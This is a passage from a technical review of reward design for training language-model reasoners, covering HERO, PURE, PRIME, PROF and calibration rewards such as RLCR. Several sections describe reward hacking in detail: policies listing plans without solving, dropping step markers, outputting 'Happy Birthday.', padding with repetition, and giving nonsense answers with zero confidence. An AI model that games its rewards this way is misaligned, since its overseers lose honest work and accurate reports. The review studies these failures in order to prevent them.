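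| Training problems | Reward | Average on easy-to-verify tests | Average on hard-to-verify tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned model) | None | 48.2 | 47.1 |
| Easy to verify | Reward model | 56.4 | 54.6 |
| Easy to verify | Verifier | 58.3 | 57.1 |
| Easy to verify | HERO | 62.0 | 66.3 |
| Hard to verify | Reward model | 55.1 | 53.7 |
| Hard to verify | Verifier | 47.4 | 54.2 |
| Hard to verify | HERO | 56.8 | 56.5 |
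| Mixed | Reward model | 55.1 | 54.0 |
| Mixed | Verifier | 56.1 | 58.9 |
| Mixed | HERO | 58.8 | 64.1 |

HERO has the best average in every comparison, and the study is one of the few on combined rewards that also trains on each signal alone with the same data. The gains vary a lot. On easy-to-verify problems, training with HERO beat training with the verifier alone by 12.2 points on HardVerify-Math and by 0.5 on Minerva, one of the easy-to-verify tests. The choice of training problems mattered as much as the reward. On the hard-to-verify tests, a policy trained on easy-to-verify problems with the verifier alone did slightly better than one trained on hard-to-verify problems with HERO.

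*Hybrid Reinforcement* also understates the verifier's results in its discussion. It says that training with the verifier on hard-to-verify problems gave an average of 47.4 on the hard-to-verify tests, and it describes this as below the fine-tuned model's 47.1, although 47.4 is higher. In the results table, 47.4 is the average on the easy-to-verify tests, and the average on the hard-to-verify tests is 54.2.

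The training curves provide some of the better evidence for HERO. After 300 steps on easy-to-verify problems, the verifier accepted about 63% of responses from the policy trained on the verifier alone, compared with 75–78% for HERO. Adding the reward model therefore increased the verifier's acceptance rate, a gain the policy could not get just by raising its reward model score. The curves for MATH500, a test of 500 problems, are less reliable. They start at 69.2% for the verifier-only run and 72.8% for HERO, although both runs began from the same model. This 3.6-point gap before any training is nearly as large as some of the later gains.

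Tao and colleagues repeated the experiments with OctoThinker-8B-Hybrid-Base, which was weaker before training. HERO again had the best averages, leading the verifier by 2.5 to 6.4 points on the easy-to-verify tests and by 2.3 to 6.8 on the hard-to-verify ones. But after training on easy-to-verify problems, HERO scored 28.4 on HardVerify-Math, below the verifier's 31.6. With Qwen, the same training put HERO 12.2 points ahead on that test. OctoThinker also did best when trained with HERO on hard-to-verify problems, the opposite of Qwen's result.

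### Naive sums gave no gain, but they did not collapse

Tao and colleagues say that simply adding the verifier's verdict and the reward model's score destabilises training. They tested this by training on a weighted sum of the two, trying three weights for the verdict. The single-reward figures below come from the main experiment on easy-to-verify problems.

| Reward | Average on easy-to-verify tests | HardVerify-Math |
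|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 56.4 | 57.2 |
| Verifier alone | 58.3 | 61.0 |
| Sum, weight 0.1 on the verifier | 57.6 | 60.2 |
| Sum, weight 0.5 on the verifier | 58.7 | 61.4 |
| Sum, weight 0.9 on the verifier | 55.9 | 60.4 |
| HERO | 62.0 | 73.2 |

The researchers label the last column as hard-to-verify tasks, but HERO's 73.2 is its score on HardVerify-Math alone. Its average over both hard-to-verify tests is 66.3, so comparing 73.2 with another method's average would exaggerate HERO's lead.

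The sums failed to improve on the best single signal, the verifier. All three finished close to the verifier alone, and the equal-weight sum's lead of 0.4 points on both measures is too small to count as an improvement. None of the final scores suggests a collapse, but the researchers show no training curves for the sums.

The example shows how adding the two rewards can lose the verifier's distinction between right and wrong answers. Only A and B are right, but with equal weights the five rollouts total 3.5, 1.5, 3.5, 2.0 and 0.5, so C ties with A and D beats B. A weight of 0.9 on the verifier ranks the right answers above the wrong ones here, and does so in any group where the reward model scores no wrong answer 9 or more points above a right one. Yet that weight gave the lowest average on the easy-to-verify tests. This is hard to explain without knowing how widely the scores varied and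 whether the researchers rescaled them before adding.

A weighted sum, like HERO, keeps learning from groups where all the verdicts agree. This casts doubt on Tao and colleagues' main explanation for HERO's success, which is that learning from these groups lets it do better than the verifier alone. If GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a sum gives these groups exactly the same advantages as HERO, because the verdict adds the same amount to every total. HERO's lead over the sums would then have to come from mixed groups, where it keeps the reward model from overruling the verifier. Training with HERO on only the mixed groups would show how much the others contribute.

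### Which parts of HERO mattered

The researchers also tried using the reward model on only one side of the verdict, again with Qwen and easy-to-verify problems.

| Responses ranked by the reward model | Average on easy-to-verify tests | HardVerify-Math |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4 | 62.2 |
| Right answers only | 60.3 | 65.2 |
| Wrong answers only | 61.4 | 68.4 |
| Both | 62.0 | 73.2 |

Ranking the wrong answers helped more than ranking the right ones. This makes sense because a solution with one slip near the end is much closer to correct than one that misreads the question. Process rewards address the same problem by scoring the steps. The verifier also rejects some correct answers, and a good reward model will tend to rank those above the other rejected answers.

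HERO fully corrects such mistakes only when the verifier rejects the whole group. Suppose C is right but the verifier misread its format. In the all-wrong group, C gets the highest advantage, 1.32. In the mixed group, it still gets −0.71, only a little better than the −0.82 it would get from the verifier alone. The narrow range protects training from the reward model's errors, but it also limits how much the reward model can correct the verifier's mistakes.

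The width of the range made a moderate difference. When the training problems were easy to verify, widening it from 0.05 to 0.2 lowered the average on the easy-to-verify tests from 62.0 to 59.4, and the score on HardVerify-Math from 73.2 to 68.6. With mixed training problems, a width of 0.1 gave 58.8 and 71.4 on the same tests, better than either 0.05 or 0.2. Tao and colleagues suggest that mixed data needs a wider range because it produces more groups with uniform verdicts, which need more variation in reward. But the usual division by the group's standard deviation cancels the width in those groups, so any effect must come from groups with both correct and incorrect verdicts.

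A much larger reward model, with 72 billion parameters, brought little benefit. It raised the average score on the easy-to-verify tests by 0.8 points and lowered the score on HardVerify-Math by 1.8 points.

A better verifier may provide some of HERO's benefit without a reward model. The researchers replaced the verifier with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general language model prompted to judge whether each answer was right. After training on easy-to-verify problems, the policy trained with this judge averaged 62.5 on the hard-to-verify tests, compared with 57.1 for the verifier alone and 66.3 for HERO. After training on mixed problems, it averaged 63.3, close to HERO's 64.1. On the easy-to-verify tests, training with the judge worked no better than training with the verifier when the training problems were easy to verify. Much of HERO's gain on the hard-to-verify tests could therefore come from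 crediting right answers that the verifier rejects, but its gain on the easy-to-verify tests needs a different explanation.

### The collapse of training on the reward model alone

The clearest instability in *Hybrid Reinforcement* came from using only the reward model. On hard-to-verify problems, the average reward climbed from below 5 to over 30 within 100 steps and passed 40 by step 150. Accuracy on MATH500 fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100 and effectively zero by step 150. On the mixed problems, accuracy reached about 80% at step 100 and then fell to nearly zero by step 150, while the reward kept rising.

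Training on easy-to-verify problems did not collapse; accuracy rose to about 80% and stayed there, and a second set of easily checked problems gave similarly stable results. Tao and colleagues point out that the reward model was trained on problems with checkable answers, so its scores are probably less reliable on other kinds. The collapse, in which reward rose while accuracy fell, fits the definition of reward hacking because MATH500 was not part of the reward. If these runs used the settings listed for Qwen, they also had no KL penalty to slow the policy's move towards responses that the reward model misjudges.

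This collapse does not appear in the main results, where training on hard-to-verify problems with the reward model alone gives 79.6% on MATH500. The tested model must therefore come from before the collapse or from another run. The table also lists identical scores for hard-to-verify and mixed training on all four easy-to-verify tests. Two training runs are very unlikely to match this closely, so one of the rows may be a copying error.

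It is also unclear whether HERO prevents the collapse. In groups where the verifier rejects every response, HERO with the usual division trains the policy on the reward model at full strength, and such groups are most common on hard-to-verify problems. The mixed groups may be enough to prevent the collapse, but the researchers plot HERO's training only on easy-to-verify problems, where training with the reward model alone was stable. They acknowledge that a policy could still exploit the reward model's remaining biases. A HERO run on the hard-to-verify problems, continued well past step 150, would be a much better test.

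### HARMO: a hybrid for questions about images

*Beyond Monolithic Rewards* (Gulhane and Indurthi, 2025) describes HARMO, a simpler hybrid for models that process images and text. HARMO uses a rule-based verifier when a question has a checkable answer and a reward model when it is open-ended, much as DeepSeek does for text. It adds a format reward and a penalty for wrong answers that are shorter than the shortest right answer in the group. It also removes the division by the standard deviation, because that division gives some prompts more influence than others.

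The experiments used a 3-billion-parameter model trained on about 21,000 questions, roughly a quarter of them open-ended. Results were averaged over three runs. Using the reward model for every question raised the average score on three visual maths tests by 7.9% relative to the untrained model. The hybrid raised it by 13.0%, or by 14.8% with the format reward. The length penalty brought the gain to 16.0% but lowered the score on one test from 25.9 to 24.1.

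This supports using a verifier where one is available. It provides less evidence about the reward model, because Gulhane and Indurthi did not train a policy on the checkable questions alone. When they replaced the reward model with a measure of each open-ended response's similarity to a reference answer, the gain fell from 14.8% to 11.7%. A more informative score for the open-ended questions therefore seems to have helped with maths, even though the verifier scored all the maths problems.

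## Scores for single steps added to a final check: PURE

HERO's reward model gives a solution a single score, so a wrong step gets the same advantage as the correct steps around it. Process reward models can avoid this by scoring every step. Researchers had used them successfully to pick the best of many finished answers, but training on their scores often failed, and DeepSeek listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) attributes these failures to the usual practice of adding up the step scores. Its method, PURE (Process Supervised Reinforcement Learning), uses the lowest step score instead. In the best version of PURE, a verifier also checks the final answer on a tenth of the problems.

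### From step scores to a return

Cheng and colleagues trained their process reward model on PRM800K, a dataset in which people judged the individual steps of maths solutions. The model reads the problem and the solution up to the current step, then scores that step. The score should be negative if the step is wrong. A blank line marks the end of a step.

The training algorithm turns these scores into a return for each step, meaning the total reward credited to it. The usual rule adds the scores from that step onwards:

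$$G_t^{\text{sum}}=\sum_{i\ge t}\gamma^{\,i-t}r_i$$

Here r_i is the score of step i, and the discount γ, at most 1, reduces the influence of distant steps. PURE instead finds the step w with the lowest score and sets

$$G_t^{\min}=\begin{cases}r_w & \text{if } t\le w\\ 0 & \text{if } t>w\end{cases}$$

PURE assigns blame to the worst step and the steps before it, and gives later steps neither credit nor blame. The following example uses a four-step solution with invented scores and γ = 1.

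| Step | Score | Return, sum | Return, minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Plan the solution | 0.8 | 1.1 | −0.5 |
| 2. Set up the equation | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| 3. Make an arithmetic mistake | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| 4. State the answer | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

Summing the step scores gives the planning step 1.1 even though the solution is wrong. The first step's return is also the score of the whole response, which makes it comparable across responses.

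| Response | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| The wrong solution above | 1.1 | −0.5 |
| The same, with a second planning step scoring 0.8 | 1.9 | −0.5 |
| A correct solution with four steps scoring 0.6 each | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Five planning steps scoring 0.8 each, and no solution | 4.0 | 0.8 |

Adding a step with a positive score always raises the sum, but no extra step can raise the minimum. The minimum has a different weakness, because leaving out a step can never lower it. In the last row, a response that never attempts the solution scores higher than a correct one under both the sum and the minimum.

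PURE implements the minimum by reweighting the scores and then adding them as usual:

$$r_i^{*}=\frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\;r_i$$

A low temperature T puts nearly all the weight on the worst step. With T = 0.1, as in the main experiments, the first step of the wrong solution gets −0.499. Cheng and colleagues also show a real nine-step rollout that begins with three planning steps and then goes wrong. Summing the rewards gave the first step a return of 2.54, while reweighting them with T = 1 gave −0.14.

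When a verifier is available, PURE takes its verdict on each rollout and subtracts the average verdict on the other rollouts for the same problem. It then adds the result to the process advantage, which has its own baseline.

### Process scores, final answers, or both

The experiments used about 8,000 problems from the MATH dataset, with eight rollouts per problem. One condition used only process scores, another used only the verifier, and the third used process scores on every problem and the verifier on about 800 chosen at random. The table gives average accuracy on five maths tests.

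| Starting model | Before training | Process only | Verifier only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

*Stop Summation* reports an average of 49.3 for process scores alone on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the five test results average 48.3, so process scores alone and the verifier alone are level on that model. Combining the two gave the best results on all three models, with a tenth as many reference answers as the verifier-only runs used. However, the process model adds information from the human labels in PRM800K. Both conditions with process scores needed about 30% as many training steps as the verifier alone to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500.

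The largest gain comes mostly from one small test, AMC23, which has 40 problems. The mixture scored 82.5% on it, and each single signal scored 60%. On the other four tests, the mixture averaged 46.0% and the single signals 45.3% or 45.4%. Cheng and colleagues report the best saved version from each run, which makes lucky results on a small test more likely. They also trained the mixture at twice the learning rate they used for process scores alone.

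### When training collapsed

| Return | Rewards | Starting model | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Process only | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Collapsed at step 25 |
| Sum | Both | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Collapsed at step 25 |
| Minimum | Process only | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Collapsed at step 270 |
| Minimum | Both | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Stable |
| Minimum | Both, process scores doubled | Qwen2.5-7B | Collapsed at step 365 |

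Training on the verifier alone was also stable. By step 80, both policies trained on the sum averaged around 30 on the tests, well below the starting model. With the minimum and no verifier, the process reward was still rising at step 270 while the rate of correct answers dropped sharply. Every run that relied on process scores alone collapsed in a similar way.

The example helps explain why the verifier did not delay the first collapse. A correct answer earns one extra point, which raises the correct solution's sum to 3.4, still below the 4.0 for planning alone. Five more planning steps would raise the planning sum to 8.0. With the minimum instead of the sum, the same point raises the correct solution from 0.6 to 1.6, well above the 0.8 for planning alone.

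That calculation applies only to the checked problems, which the policy had no obvious way to distinguish from the others. If it treats all problems alike, the check adds an average of 0.1 to a correct solution, giving 0.7 against 0.8. The mixture's stability therefore suggests that the real difference in process scores was smaller than in the example, or that the run ended before the difference mattered.

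The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using the minimum either. A sum over many steps is much larger than a single score, so switching to the minimum also reduces the weight of the process reward. A run with the sum scaled down to the same range would separate the two changes.

### How the policies exploited the scores

Cheng and colleagues describe three kinds of reward hacking. In one, policies trained on the sum of the step scores learned to plan without solving the problem. When asked to compute a trigonometric expression, one policy listed seven steps of identities to apply but never calculated anything.

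A second kind of reward hacking came from an unsuitable baseline. The researchers subtracted the other rollouts' average score per step from every step, so responses with more steps lost more reward. The policy then stopped writing the blank lines that separate steps, and the process model treated the whole response as one step. In the published example, the policy gave the length of a median as √545, when the correct length is 30. Spreading the baseline over tokens instead of steps removed this incentive.

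In the third kind, the policy wrote "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. The runs without a verifier eventually ended this way. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the process model, which scores each step without seeing what follows, so its scores can't reflect that the solution never comes. Taking the minimum probably contributes, since it rewards the policy for leaving out every step that might score badly.

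Training collapsed differently when the process scores were doubled. At step 361, long, highly repetitive responses with correct final answers began to appear. The verifier accepted them, and training collapsed within five updates. Cheng and colleagues conclude that these false positives caused the collapse, but giving them zero reward helped little. They found that the policy had switched to repeating itself in different words, which their repetition measure missed. This plausibly explains why zero reward helped little, but it leaves the causal claim without a successful test.

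### PRIME: a process model that learns during training

Like any fixed reward model, a process model becomes less reliable as the policy changes, and updating it normally requires new step labels. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, avoid this cost by learning the step scores from final verdicts alone. Their method, PRIME, trains a second language model π_φ and scores each token by

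$$r_\phi(y_t)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t\mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid y_{<t})}$$

where π_ref is a fixed reference model. With their setting of β = 0.05, a token that π_φ considers twice as likely as π_ref does earns 0.035. The token scores add up to a score for the whole response, and training adjusts π_φ so that this total predicts the verifier's verdict. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) had introduced this kind of process model and found that adding step labels brought no further improvement.

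In each round, PRIME first updates π_φ on the policy's latest rollouts and the verifier's verdicts on them. It then computes separate advantages from the token scores and the verdicts, and adds them. PRIME uses its verifier on every response, while PURE uses its verifier on a tenth of the problems.

After 240 steps, PRIME averaged 41.0 on seven maths and programming tests, compared with 36.9 for the verifier alone. It needed only 40% as many steps to reach the same training accuracy, but each step took 680 seconds instead of 531. The gain depended on the algorithm, and with GRPO it was only 1.7 points, from 36.1 to 37.8.

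Cui and colleagues also compared process models that were updated during training with one that stayed fixed. The fixed model was very accurate at first in telling right responses from wrong ones, but its accuracy gradually fell as the policy changed, while the updated models became more accurate. A process model that began as a copy of the initial policy, and so gave every token a score of zero at first, worked better than one trained beforehand on 500,000 extra examples.

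PRIME sums future scores, as PURE's failed version did, but was still ahead of the verifier-only baseline after 800 steps, so summing alone isn't enough to cause a collapse. One difference is that PRIME's total is a prediction of correctness. Padding raises that total only if π_φ wrongly associates padding with correct answers, and the next update can correct that error.

Cui and colleagues compare PRIME's scores to reward shaping, a technique that speeds up learning without changing the best policy. The usual guarantee requires the added scores to have the same total for every complete response to a prompt. PRIME's totals differ between responses, so it preserves the best policy only if its predictions rank right answers above wrong ones.

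*Stop Summation* lists PRIME's final model at an average of 48.9, below PURE's 53.3. However, PRIME's listed AMC23 score of 57.8% is impossible on a test of 40 problems, and apparently comes from a different set of AMC problems. On the other four tests, PRIME averages 46.7 and PURE 46.0.

### Process scores as a filter

*Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses process scores to choose which rollouts to train on and leaves them out of the reward. Its method, PROF (Process Consistency Filter), samples more rollouts than it needs and separates the right answers from the wrong ones. It ranks each group by average step score, with a penalty for responses that have only one step or too many. It then keeps the right answers whose reasoning scored best, while making the numbers of right and wrong answers as equal as possible.

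Suppose five of eight rollouts are right and the method keeps four. It drops the three right answers with the lowest process scores and one wrong answer. The remaining four have GRPO advantages of 1, 1, −1 and −1. These depend only on the verifier, so a wrong answer with excellent steps can't receive a positive advantage. However, a group whose answers are all right or all wrong gives no training signal.

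One version of PROF drops wrong answers at random, and the other uses the process scores to choose which ones to drop. The paper says the second version removes wrong answers with sound steps, but its formula, taken literally, keeps them. The formula reverses the sign of the score for wrong answers and then keeps the answers that rank lowest.

| Starting model | Verifier only | Process scores added | Filter, right answers only | Filter, both sets |
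|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2 | 35.3 | 40.2 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9 | 47.3 | 50.6 | 51.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23.6 | 15.7 | 25.4 | 22.7 |

These are averages over five maths tests. Adding the process scores to the verdict gave worse results than using the verdict alone on all three models, and did worst on Llama, whose solutions probably differed most from the Qwen solutions used to train the process model. The policy's entropy fell towards zero and its responses grew uncontrollably long. The researchers had averaged the step scores, so reward hacking doesn't require summing them either. They suggest that the policy raised its average by writing verbose, repetitive steps.

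Filtering takes extra computation, but PROF also beat GRPO on the 7-billion-parameter model when computation was matched. Random filtering was only slightly better than GRPO, so the process scores contributed to the gain.

The evidence for better reasoning is weaker. Claude, Anthropic's language model, found flaws in 26% of the untrained 7-billion-parameter model's correct responses. Dropping the half with the lowest process scores removed 66% of the flawed ones, compared with the 50% that random selection would remove. After training, 8% of correct responses were flawed with GRPO and 6% with PROF. The problems were different before and after training, but these figures suggest rewarding the final answer accounted for most of the improvement.

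### Results from 2026

Later work mostly supports restricting the process reward. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) adds process scores to the advantage, but first subtracts the wrong answers' average score from the score of each wrong answer. In the paper's example, a fluent solution with the wrong answer has a process score of 0.736 and the average for wrong answers is 0.643, so the bonus shrinks to 0.093. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 74.9% on MATH-500, compared with 69.7% for a verifier-only method with twice as many rollouts.

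PURE applies the subtraction only to wrong answers, so it removes a term that pushes the policy towards wrong answers in general. This is a better reason to expect the method to help than the one in the paper, which argues that the subtraction leaves the average update unchanged and only reduces noise. The paper's argument would hold if the method subtracted the same amount from every rollout.

*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) tested process scores on an AI agent that edits videos. When the scores had a fixed weight, the process reward kept rising after update 30 while the outcome reward fell. The researchers suggest that the agent used too many of its limited interactions on behaviour that the process judge scored highly, such as inspecting the video and reflecting. Lowering the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 reduced the problem. The average score on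 three types of task was then 0.568, only slightly above the 0.559 for outcome rewards alone. On a fourth type, the gain over the untrained model was larger, at 0.141 compared with 0.050 for outcome rewards alone.

Process scores can also help where the final check is insufficient. In *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026), training on final answers alone made models worse at abductive problems, which ask for an explanation of given facts. The models regained the lost performance when the reward, still gated on the final answer, also gave a weight of 0.2 to matching the steps of a reference solution.

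A process model's accuracy on benchmarks is a poor guide to whether it is safe to train on. Of the models Cheng and colleagues compared on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first error, theirs scored highest, but every policy trained on it alone eventually exploited it. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that researchers should instead judge these models by the policies trained on them.

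### Does the final check prevent hacking?

PURE adds the final check to the process scores, so whether the check can outweigh a bad process score depends on how large that score can get. When the step scores were summed, the check neither prevented nor delayed the collapse. When the minimum step score was used, the check kept training stable for the length of the reported run, but doubling the process scores led to a collapse on another model. Even with the minimum, then, the check is more likely to delay a collapse than to prevent it permanently. Checking every answer is not enough either, since Ye and colleagues' policies exploited averaged process scores even though every response received a verdict.

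PRIME uses the verdict both as a reward and as training data for the process model, so wrong answers produced by an exploit become the examples needed to correct the scores. PROF gives the verdict the most control, because the verdict alone determines whether an update makes a response more or less likely. A policy can still learn whatever style the process model prefers among right answers, but it can't benefit from that style when the answer is wrong.

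All three methods depend on what the verifier accepts. A repetitive response with the right answer counts as a success in PURE and trains PRIME's process model to reward repetition. PROF would drop the response only if it had too many steps or got a low score from PROF's process model.

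## Rewards for honesty: calibrated confidence and confessions

A verifier gives a lucky guess the same reward as a well-founded answer, and it gives zero to both a confident mistake and an admission of ignorance. Training on this reward alone therefore gives a model no reason to express doubt. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri et al., 2025) has the model state how likely its answer is to be right, and adds a reward for the accuracy of that estimate to the reward for the answer. In OpenAI's confessions method, in contrast, the model answers first and then reports on its own answer, and the reward for the report does not affect the reward for the answer.

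### Why the likeliest answer pays best

Damani and colleagues call their method RLCR, for Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. If z is the verifier's 0-or-1 verdict, the reward is

$$R=z-(q-z)^2$$

The squared error is called the Brier score. A right answer with a confidence of 0.9 gets a reward of 0.99, a wrong answer with the same confidence gets −0.81, and a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.1 gets −0.01.

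Suppose an answer has a chance p of being right. Its expected reward is

$$p\,[1-(1-q)^2]-(1-p)\,q^2 \;=\; 2pq-q^2 \;=\; p^2-(q-p)^2$$

The last term is zero when q = p and lowers the reward otherwise, so the best confidence is p, which gives an expected reward of p². Since p² rises with p, the policy also maximizes its expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be right. At the best confidence, an answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.36, and one with a 30% chance has an expected reward of 0.09.

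A score that is best on average when the stated probability is the true one is called a proper scoring rule. The logarithmic score is also proper, but adding it to correctness can reward wrong answers. It gives a right answer 1 + ln q and a wrong one ln(1 − q). If p = 0.2 and the policy states 0.2, the expected reward is

$$0.2+0.2\ln 0.2+0.8\ln 0.8\approx-0.30$$

An answer that is certain to be wrong earns ln 1 = 0 if the policy states zero confidence in it. The policy therefore gets a higher reward for writing nonsense with zero confidence than for making its best guess. Under RLCR, the best guess gets the higher reward, 0.04 compared with 0 for the nonsense.

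The table gives the expected reward when the stated confidence equals p.

| Chance of being right | Correctness and Brier score | Correctness and log score | Correctness and doubled Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.23 | −0.08 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | −0.30 | −0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.19 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.48 |

Damani and colleagues prove a general condition. Let λ be the reward for a right answer and S(q, z) the penalty for stating q when the verdict is z. When q is already at its best value, a tiny change in q makes no difference, so the expected reward rises with p at the rate

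$$\lambda-\bigl[S(p,1)-S(p,0)\bigr]$$

This must not be negative for any p. For the Brier score, the bracket is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1, so λ = 1 is just large enough. For the log score, it is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches zero, so no fixed λ is large enough. The weights therefore cannot be chosen freely. Doubling the Brier penalty while keeping λ = 1 gives an answer that is certain to be wrong a higher expected reward than any other answer with less than a 50% chance of being correct.

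### Accuracy and calibration on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

The main experiments used GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B, without a KL penalty and without dividing by the standard deviation. One training set had 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. The researchers removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from some questions, making them much harder to answer. The other set had 15,000 maths problems with numerical answers. The model wrote its reasoning and answer, then an analysis of what might be wrong, then its confidence.

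To measure calibration, the researchers sorted answers into ten bands by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands. This average is the expected calibration error (ECE), where zero means perfect calibration.

| Training task | Reward | Accuracy, same task | ECE, same task | Accuracy, other tasks | ECE, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | None (untrained) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
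| HotpotQA | Correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Maths | None (untrained) | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Maths | Correctness | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Maths | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

RLCR greatly improved calibration on the training task with almost no loss of accuracy. On other tasks, accuracy rose in one case and fell in the other. Correctness-only training worsened calibration on unfamiliar tasks, and RLCR roughly halved the error, though the remaining gap of 0.21 or 0.25 is still large. Two other models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, lost less than a point of accuracy on HotpotQA. Calibration improved less there for one of them, Qwen3-8B, with an ECE of 0.23 compared with 0.36.

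The correctness-only model had never learned to state a confidence, and its prompt didn't ask for an analysis of doubts. Damani and colleagues checked whether the analysis explained the difference. Giving the correctness-only model the same instructions lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model without the analysis still reached 0.09, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

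They also compared RLCR with a separate 7-billion-parameter classifier trained to predict whether the correctness-only model's answers were right. RLCR was better calibrated on unfamiliar tasks, but the classifier was better at telling right answers from wrong ones on maths. Given a random right answer and a random wrong one, the classifier assigned higher confidence to the right one 78% of the time, compared with 67% for RLCR. This measure, the AUROC, matters because a model can have a perfect ECE by always stating its average accuracy. On CommonsenseQA, the correctness-only model seemed well calibrated only because it was always 85–100% confident and happened to be right about 90% of the time.

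### When wrong answers pay

Damani and colleagues confirmed the problem with the log score in a game designed to be uncertain. The model saw up to five draws from five options and guessed the next one, but it could also give an invalid answer with zero confidence. When trained with the log score, it gave invalid answers almost every time, so its calibration was perfect and its accuracy was zero. With the Brier score, it guessed correctly 34.4% of the time. On HotpotQA, the model trained with the log score did not collapse in this way and reached 59.5% accuracy. Training there on the Brier score without a correctness reward did cause a collapse, because a blank answer with zero confidence then earns the maximum reward.

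In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found the log-score problem on ordinary datasets as well. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with several rewards, again without dividing by the standard deviation. The table gives accuracy on some of their question groups.

| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, hard | HotpotQA-Modified, easy | HotpotQA-Modified, hard |
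|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 32.3% | 41.9% | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier score | 31.2% | 39.8% | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and doubled Brier score | 31.9% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and log score | 27.5% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier–log hybrid | 31.7% | 29.2% | 61.1% | 19.2% |

With the log score, a sure failure earns a higher expected reward than any answer with less than about a 65% chance of being correct. The policies trained on the log score or the doubled Brier score lost most on hard questions, as the theory predicts, and some answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The theory doesn't explain why they lost so little on the hard BigMath problems. Perhaps the policy learned one behaviour for the whole dataset, and BigMath has many easy problems on which trying to answer earns more reward. A smaller weight on the log score, 1/ln 202 or about 0.19,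 caused no visible hacking. It still favours a sure failure over answers with a tiny chance of being correct, but clipping the stated confidence at 1/203 would remove that incentive.

Tan and colleagues describe accuracy under all their safe rewards as largely similar to accuracy under correctness-only training. But with the Brier–log hybrid, which satisfies the theory's conditions, accuracy fell by almost 13 points on hard DeepMath problems and from 53.1% to 33.1% on easy ones.

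The size of the incentive may be the reason. Under RLCR, a right answer earns 2q more than a wrong one with the same confidence q. At a confidence of 0.1 the difference is 0.2, compared with 1 for correctness alone, so a policy that states low confidence gains little reward by answering correctly. The hybrid gives q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, a difference of only 0.11 at the same confidence. The proofs guarantee that the best answer earns the highest reward, but not that the margin is large enough to drive learning. GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards would restore the size of the update when every rollout in a group states the same confidence.

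### Separate credit for the answer and the confidence

RLCR has another possible weakness. GRPO gives every token of a rollout the same advantage, so a badly chosen confidence changes the update for the reasoning before it. The alternative is to compute two advantages and apply each to its own part of the response:

$$\Delta\theta\;\propto\;A_{\text{answer}}\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{answer}}\nabla\log\pi(y_t)\;+\;A_{\text{conf}}\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{confidence}}\nabla\log\pi(y_t)$$

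Here Δθ is the change in the parameters and y_t is token t. Clipping is left out. The example below divides by the standard deviation and uses the Brier score for both methods, so they differ only in how they assign credit.

| Verdict | Stated confidence | RLCR reward | RLCR advantage, all tokens | Separate advantage, answer | Separate advantage, confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.9 | 0.99 | 1.41 | 1 | 1 |
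| Right | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 1 | −1 |
| Wrong | 0.9 | −0.81 | −1.41 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong | 0.1 | −0.01 | −0.16 | −1 | 1 |

In the second row, RLCR slightly reinforces a confidence that was far too low and gives the correct reasoning hardly any credit. In the fourth row, it slightly discourages a sensible expression of doubt. These errors partly cancel over many rollouts, but they add noise. Separate advantages give each part the right sign.

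In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) use separate advantages in a method called DCPO. Its confidence reward is minus the absolute difference between the stated confidence and a target that combines the rollout's own correctness with the share of correct rollouts in its group. They trained Qwen3-8B on maths and tested it on five competition and benchmark sets.

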